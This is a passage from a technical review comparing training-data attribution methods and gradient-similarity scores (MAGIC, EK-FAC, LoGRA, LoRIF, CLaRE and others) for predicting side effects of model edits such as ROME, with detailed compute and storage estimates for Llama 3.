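Setting a training example's weight to 0 removes the example. MAGIC computes the derivatives with respect to these weights exactly, by running backpropagation through every step of training, including the optimizer's running averages. This way, the estimate accounts for how an early change affects all the later steps. It is still a linear approximation, but only in the data weights, so the model's parameters can move a long way during training without making it inaccurate.

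Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B, each time leaving out a random 1 percent of the training examples. MAGIC's predictions of the resulting losses had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. Two established gradient methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (a refinement of K-FAC), did no better than random guessing. MAGIC became less accurate when they left out 20 percent of the data. It also requires a training procedure whose result changes smoothly with the weights given to the training examples, and analyzing each test question takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

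EK-FAC is a credible baseline. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. But the paper mainly examined which passages scored highest, which is a much less demanding test than predicting the result of retraining.

A second group, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), confirmed the gap in *Bergson*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared four methods' predictions with the results of 400 retrained models. MAGIC's Spearman correlation was 0.98. SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients as constant within each, reached 0.39. EK-FAC and TrackStar, which use only the final model, reached 0.26 and 0.18.

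MAGIC was also used to find the tokens that contributed most to a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of biosecurity. Retraining without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10 percent raised it by 0.003.

Methods that use one checkpoint do better when training is short. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models for 16 steps and removed one text at a time. On GPT-2, the correlation with the true effect was 0.52 for TrackStar and 0.66 for the full version of EK-FAC. It was 0.85 for AdamW-influence, which follows each text's update through the remaining optimizer steps. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the correlations were 0.63 for a reduced version of AdamW-influence and 0.37 for TrackStar. Neither this test nor Quirke and colleagues' included a plain cosine.

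Liu, Zhou and colleagues found a use for the plain inner product. While fine-tuning Llama 3.2 on general instructions, they computed it at every step between each example and a sample dialogue summary, then dropped the half of each batch with the lowest values. Recomputing the product at each step avoids the problem of outdated gradients. The model's perplexity on new summaries, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, ended at 5.11 with the best variant and 6.31 without selection. They didn't compare this with dropping examples at random, so part of the gain may have come from training on less unrelated data.

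### Which corrections could help with edits

Not all of these gains would carry over to predicting side effects. Normalisation helps in tracing because it stops training examples with large gradients from dominating every ranking. That problem doesn't arise when ranking control facts for a single edit, so normalising there only removes information about how sensitive each fact is to weight changes.

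The optimizer correction suits fine-tuning with Adam better than it suits ROME, which changes the weights by a formula. Following the whole editing process, as MAGIC does for training, would amount to computing the edit itself, and it would then be simpler to measure the control facts on the edited model.

Curvature is the most promising correction for ROME and its relatives. K-FAC approximates a layer's curvature with two matrices, *A* for how its inputs vary together and *S* for how its error signals do. For one output matrix at one token, and leaving out the damping that keeps the inverses stable, the corrected inner product is

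$$(k_x^{\top} A^{-1} k_y)\,(\delta_x^{\top} S^{-1} \delta_y)$$

If *A* and ROME's *C* come from the same keys, they differ only by a constant factor. The first part of the formula is then proportional to the numerator of ROME's interference coefficient, *p*. A curvature-corrected score would therefore rank control facts by the same key overlap that ROME uses, but would still multiply it by the agreement between error signals, which is a poor guide to facts unrelated to the edit. The correction might improve GradSim without making it as good as *p* alone.

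The main tests of gradient similarity on edits don't settle this, because Qin et al., Baser et al. and Huang et al. all used cosine similarity without correcting for the optimizer or curvature, although Huang et al. did restrict it to the edited layer.

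## What full gradients cost, and cheaper substitutes

GradSim takes less than a second to compare two facts on a large GPU. Comparing thousands of facts with each other becomes a problem for time and memory, because a full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Other versions of GradSim avoid much of this computation and storage, and some of them give exactly the same score.

### One score, step by step

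Scoring a pair of facts requires a forward pass, a loss calculation and a backward pass for each fact, then a cosine similarity between the two gradients over every parameter.

As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes four. Computing a gradient requires both, so it takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. In Llama 3, CLaRE uses only the first 9 of 32 layers, or about 0.3 of a forward pass, which is roughly a tenth of the arithmetic for a gradient.

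Baser and colleagues give both scores the same time complexity, O(*L* · *d*²), where *L* is the number of layers and *d* the length of the hidden state. This notation ignores constant factors, including that factor of ten. The scores differ much more in storage, because a gradient takes O(*L* · *d*²) numbers per fact and a hidden state takes only *d*. For Llama 3, at four bytes per number, a gradient takes 32.1 GB and a hidden state 16 KB.

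### Measurements on seven models

Baser and colleagues measured both scores on one H200, a GPU with 141 GB of memory. The table gives GradSim first and CLaRE second.

| Model | Seconds per pair | Peak memory (GB) | Stored per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.80 / 0.31 | 18.2 / 7.0 | 6.2 GB / 6.4 KB |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.77 / 0.31 | 37.4 / 13.0 | 12.9 GB / 12.3 KB |
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.76 / 0.31 | 68.5 / 23.9 | 24.2 GB / 16.4 KB |
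| Mistral (7B) | 0.83 / 0.31 | 81.5 / 28.5 | 29.0 GB / 16.4 KB |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 0.87 / 0.31 | 87.5 / 30.0 | 30.5 GB / 14.3 KB |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.92 / 0.31 | 87.5 / 30.0 | 30.5 GB / 14.3 KB |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.92 / 0.31 | 91.8 / 31.5 | 32.1 GB / 16.4 KB |

On average, CLaRE was 2.74 times faster than GradSim, but this is a poor measure of how much arithmetic it saves. GPT-2 XL took slightly longer than GPT-J, which has four times as many parameters. The cosine between two short hidden states took 0.101 seconds, though a GPU should need far less than a millisecond. Nearly every step took close to 0.1 seconds per fact, whatever the model's size, which suggests a fixed delay in the measuring code. GradSim has seven timed steps and CLaRE has three, so the delay alone would make CLaRE 2.3 times faster.

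Subtracting 0.1 seconds per step leaves between 0.06 and 0.22 seconds for GradSim and about 0.006 for CLaRE, so GradSim takes between 11 and 43 times as long. This estimate is very imprecise because the remainders are so small, but CLaRE's real speed advantage is probably larger than reported.

The memory figures depend on the implementation too. Llama 3 takes up about 30 GB, and so does each gradient. Together, the model and two gradients account for nearly all of GradSim's peak of 92 GB. (The measurements appear to be in binary gigabytes; 32.1 decimal GB is 29.9 binary GB.) A program could lower the peak to around 60 GB by storing only the first gradient in full. As backpropagation produces each layer's part of the second, the program would multiply it by the matching part of the first and then discard it. Nearly all of CLaRE's 31.5 GB is the model.

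### From one pair to a whole corpus

Baser and colleagues' corpus has 11,427 facts, which form 65.3 million pairs. Storing Llama 3's gradients for all the facts would take 367 TB, while the hidden states take 187 MB.

The comparison takes much longer if the program doesn't store the gradients. At the measured speeds, computing every gradient once takes about 68 minutes in total, while recomputing both gradients for every pair would take 1.9 years. The program could instead hold two gradients in GPU memory, compare both with other gradients as it recomputes them, and then move on to the next two. This would still require about 33 million gradient computations, or at least 135 days. Hidden states avoid the problem because a single matrix multiplication can compare all of them.

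Someone planning a single edit only needs to compare the edited fact with each control fact. The program can keep the edited fact's gradient in memory, compute the control facts' gradients one at a time, and save only each similarity score. For the whole corpus, this takes under two hours and almost no storage.

For a single edit, though, making the edit and checking the results takes even less arithmetic. It requires two forward passes per control fact, one before the edit and one after, while a gradient takes the equivalent of three. The edit itself adds little when there are thousands of control facts. The passes before the edit can be reused, so testing *E* edits separately takes *E* + 1 forward passes per control fact. Gradients therefore start to save arithmetic at about three edits, but only if the program can store them. A score is also useful if an editing method requires a list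 of facts to protect before it changes any weights.

### Restricting the gradient to the edited matrix

ROME changes only one MLP output matrix, which in Llama 3 has 58.7 million entries (14,336 × 4,096). Its gradient takes 235 MB, about 137 times less than the full gradient, and storing these gradients for the corpus would take 2.7 TB. Backpropagation can also stop once it reaches the edited layer.

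Computing the gradient for only the edited matrix loses nothing relevant when predicting a ROME edit, because the other parameters don't change. MEMIT usually changes several matrices, so predicting its edits requires the gradient for each. When fine-tuning changes every layer, using only some layers' gradients may leave out relevant information. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that a subset of layers is not enough to capture a training example's overall influence.

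### Keeping keys and error signals

A program can save much more by never forming the gradient matrix. At each token, the gradient is the error signal times the key, so the program can store just those two vectors. The sum over pairs of tokens described earlier then gives the exact inner product of two facts' gradients. Pruthi and colleagues described the version for a single input vector in 2020, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues use the general version in their software library.

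For a matrix with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs and a text of *T* tokens, the vectors contain $T(N_i + N_o)$ numbers and the full matrix contains $N_i N_o$. With 15 tokens, the vectors for Llama 3's output matrix contain 15 × 18,432 = 276,480 numbers, about 212 times fewer than the full matrix's 58.7 million. They take up 1.1 MB per fact and 12.6 GB for the whole corpus. The vectors take less space than the matrix for any text shorter than about 3,190 tokens.

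Comparing two facts using the vectors also takes less computation, but only for short texts. The sum has *T*² terms, so at 15 tokens it takes about 4.1 million multiplications, 14 times fewer than multiplying the two full matrices entry by entry. The advantage disappears at about 56 tokens. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' library estimates how much computation each method needs for each layer and operation, and picks the one that needs less. Most facts in editing research are much shorter than 56 tokens, so the vectors should nearly always be the better choice.

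The same method works for the whole model. Based on the dimensions of Llama 3's matrices, the vectors for a 15-token fact take about 0.17 GB, and the corpus takes 1.9 TB instead of 367 TB. One or two ordinary disks could therefore store the data needed to compute exact GradSim scores for every pair.

Storing the vectors separately also lets a researcher later compute the key cosine on its own, correct it for the covariance, or leave out some of the tokens. A stored gradient matrix has already mixed the vectors together.

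### Random projection

Random projection reduces a gradient to a fixed number of entries, whatever the length of the text. The program multiplies the gradient by a matrix *G* with *d* rows, whose entries are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. The inner product of two projected gradients is then right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G g_x) \cdot (G g_y)\big] = g_x \cdot g_y$$

A single projection to *d* dimensions gives an error of about 1/√*d* in the cosine, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.004 for 65,536. Halving the error takes four times as many dimensions.

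The error depends on the lengths of the gradients, not on how similar they are. *GRASP* (2026) gives a bound of this kind. If projection preserves squared lengths to within a fraction ε, the error in the inner product of *a* and *b* is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2\right)$$

This is harmless for two reworded versions of one fact, whose cosine is near 0.9, but it can hide the differences between control facts whose cosines are all close to zero. If the true cosines had a standard deviation of 0.01, the projected scores would correlate with them at about 0.54 with 4,096 dimensions and 0.93 with 65,536.

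The theory is less complete for scores that also correct for curvature. In *GraSS*, Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard guarantee covers distances between gradients and doesn't fully extend to these scores. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) addresses this gap by working out when projection preserves several kinds of influence estimate.

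### Projecting keys and error signals separately

The projection matrix can be a bigger problem than the gradient. For an 8-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 dimensions, it would take up 128 TB. Choe and colleagues avoid this with a method called LoGRA, which projects the key and the error signal separately and then multiplies the results:

$$\sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\,\delta_t)\,(P_{\text{in}}\,k_t)^{\top}$$

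The projection matrices take about 1 GB, and the program never forms the full gradient. For a model with *n* parameters and *k* dimensions, the complexity of projection falls from O(*nk*) to O(√(*nk*)). Pruthi and colleagues proposed the same two-sided projection in an appendix four years earlier, and Chang and colleagues use it in TrackStar.

Two-sided projection can be much noisier than the usual formula suggests. For one matrix at one token, projecting the key and the error signal to 256 dimensions each gives 65,536 entries, and each of the two cosines has an error of up to about 0.06. If the error signals are perpendicular and the keys have a cosine of 0.8, the product should be zero but will typically be off by 0.05. An ordinary projection to 65,536 dimensions would be off by only 0.004. Adding up many tokens and layers should average out some of this noise, but the example describes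 facts that share a subject, and an editor most needs to rank those correctly.

Projection also saves little space for short facts. The exact vectors for one matrix and 15 tokens contain only about four times as many numbers as a 65,536-entry projection. Projection is far more useful for long training passages and large corpora, which it was designed for.

### Storing gradients or recomputing them

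Choe and colleagues compared passages totalling a billion tokens with answers from Llama 3, using two methods. EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients for each new batch of questions, while LoGRA stores projections of them, which took up 3.5 TB. After storing them, LoGRA compared 79,004 pairs per second, about 6,500 times as many as EK-FAC.

EK-FAC would have needed 11,300 GPU hours for 256 questions. Choe and colleagues give prices of about $4 an hour for the GPU and $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage. At those prices, EK-FAC would have cost roughly $45,000, compared with about $900 to store LoGRA's files for a year. In smaller tests against retrained models, LoGRA was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than a plain gradient inner product.

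TrackStar's index for 365 million passages takes up 87 TB at 65,536 dimensions. With that many dimensions, accuracy had begun to level off for models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters but was still rising for the 8-billion-parameter model. Memory limits kept Chang and colleagues from using more dimensions. They suggest that factual knowledge needs many dimensions because separate facts about so many entities are hard to compress. GradSim compares this kind of knowledge, so it may need more dimensions than tracing writing style or broad topics does.

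### Recent compression methods

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses LoGRA's projected gradients further. It approximates each gradient matrix by a column vector times a row vector, or by a sum of a few such products. With a single product, a 256 × 256 matrix takes 512 numbers to store instead of 65,536.

The test used GPT-2 Small and about 233,000 training passages. Accuracy is the Spearman correlation between a method's predictions and the outputs of models retrained on parts of the data. The time is for 487 questions.

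| Method | Storage (GB) | Time | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing gradients | 2 | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| LoRIF, large | 511 | 287 s | 0.343 |
| LoGRA, large | 575 | 211 s | 0.312 |
| Plain inner product | 575 | 210 s | 0.058 |
| LoGRA, medium | 144 | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, medium | 17 | 26 s | 0.207 |
| LoGRA, small | 36 | 16 s | 0.137 |
| LoRIF, small | 4 | 3 s | 0.139 |

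At the two smaller sizes, LoRIF was about as accurate as LoGRA and used roughly a ninth of the storage. Reading the files from disk took up 96 percent of the large LoGRA run's time, so smaller files also save time. For a given amount of storage, increasing the number of dimensions helped more than approximating each gradient more precisely.

Unlike LoGRA, the plain inner product doesn't correct for curvature, and it did very badly even with projections of the same size. In this test, how a method compared the gradients mattered more than how much detail it stored.

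On larger models, Li, Le and colleagues measured how much one training step on the retrieved passages raised the probability of the answer. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, LoGRA's passages raised it by 0.55 points, using 1,639 GB. LoRIF's passages raised it by 0.50 points using 81 GB, and by 0.99 points using 647 GB and more dimensions. They also ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model, for which a single full gradient would take 280 GB.

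LoRIF's compression is less useful for short facts. A matrix's gradient at a single token is already a column vector times a row vector, and for 15 tokens it is a sum of 15 such products. Storing those vectors, which are the keys and error signals, preserves the gradient exactly.

GraSS, a method from Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, reduces computation instead. It keeps only some of the gradient entries, chosen at random or by a short optimisation. It then applies a sparse projection, which typically adds each remaining entry to one of the outputs. A version for linear layers compressed gradients up to 165 percent faster than LoGRA on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tested random selection, with a method that follows training through Adam's steps. Keeping 8,192 entries per layer instead of 512 improved accuracy on all three models but took longer.

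### The options compared

The table compares these options for Llama 3 and the corpus of 11,427 facts. The figures are calculated from the sizes of the vectors and matrices, assuming 15 tokens per fact and four bytes per number.

| What the program stores | Per fact | Whole corpus | Backward pass? | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 32.1 GB | 367 TB | Yes | Nothing |
| Keys and error signals, all matrices | 0.17 GB | 1.9 TB | Yes | Nothing |
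| Gradient of the edited matrix | 235 MB | 2.7 TB | Partial | Other parameters |
| Keys and error signals, edited matrix | 1.1 MB | 12.6 GB | Partial | Other parameters |
| Projection to 65,536 dimensions | 262 KB | 3.0 GB | Yes | Some accuracy |
| Key at the subject's last token | 57 KB | 0.66 GB | No | Error signals, other tokens |
| Hidden state for CLaRE | 16 KB | 0.19 GB | No | Error signals, other tokens |

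Every option that approximates or reproduces GradSim needs at least part of a backward pass for each fact. Li, Le and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for LoRIF, which must compute a gradient for every training passage before anyone can query it.

A version of GradSim that uses less compute or memory keeps the original's weaknesses as a predictor of side effects. If it computes the same cosine exactly, it ranks control facts in the same order and has the same moderate correlations with side effects. Projection adds noise to that ranking. Restricting the gradient to the edited matrix changes the score, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this alone doesn't fix the weaknesses.

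### Scores without a backward pass

ROME's interference coefficient can be calculated from the key at the end of the subject's name and the inverse covariance matrix. Getting the key takes only a forward pass up to the edited layer, and ROME already computes the matrix, which takes up 0.8 GB. The calculation needs only slightly more resources than CLaRE, and the coefficient comes directly from the formula for the edit. No published study seems to have compared the coefficient with CLaRE as a predictor of side effects.

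Baser and colleagues' timings for CLaRE don't include the computation needed to find the right layer. Causal tracing runs the model again for each hidden state it restores, so 32 layers and 15 tokens require 480 forward passes per fact. Tracing 1,000 facts, as Meng and colleagues did, would take 480,000 passes, about 14 times as much arithmetic as computing a gradient for every fact in the corpus. Tracing only the last token of each subject's name would reduce this to 32,000 passes.

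Researchers have to do this only once per model, and they have already done it for many common models. They can also skip it by using the one-third-depth shortcut. In nine models for which Baser and colleagues list the last critical layer, it lies between 28 and 38 percent of the way through the network. It is unknown whether the shortcut works as well in models much larger than Llama 3.
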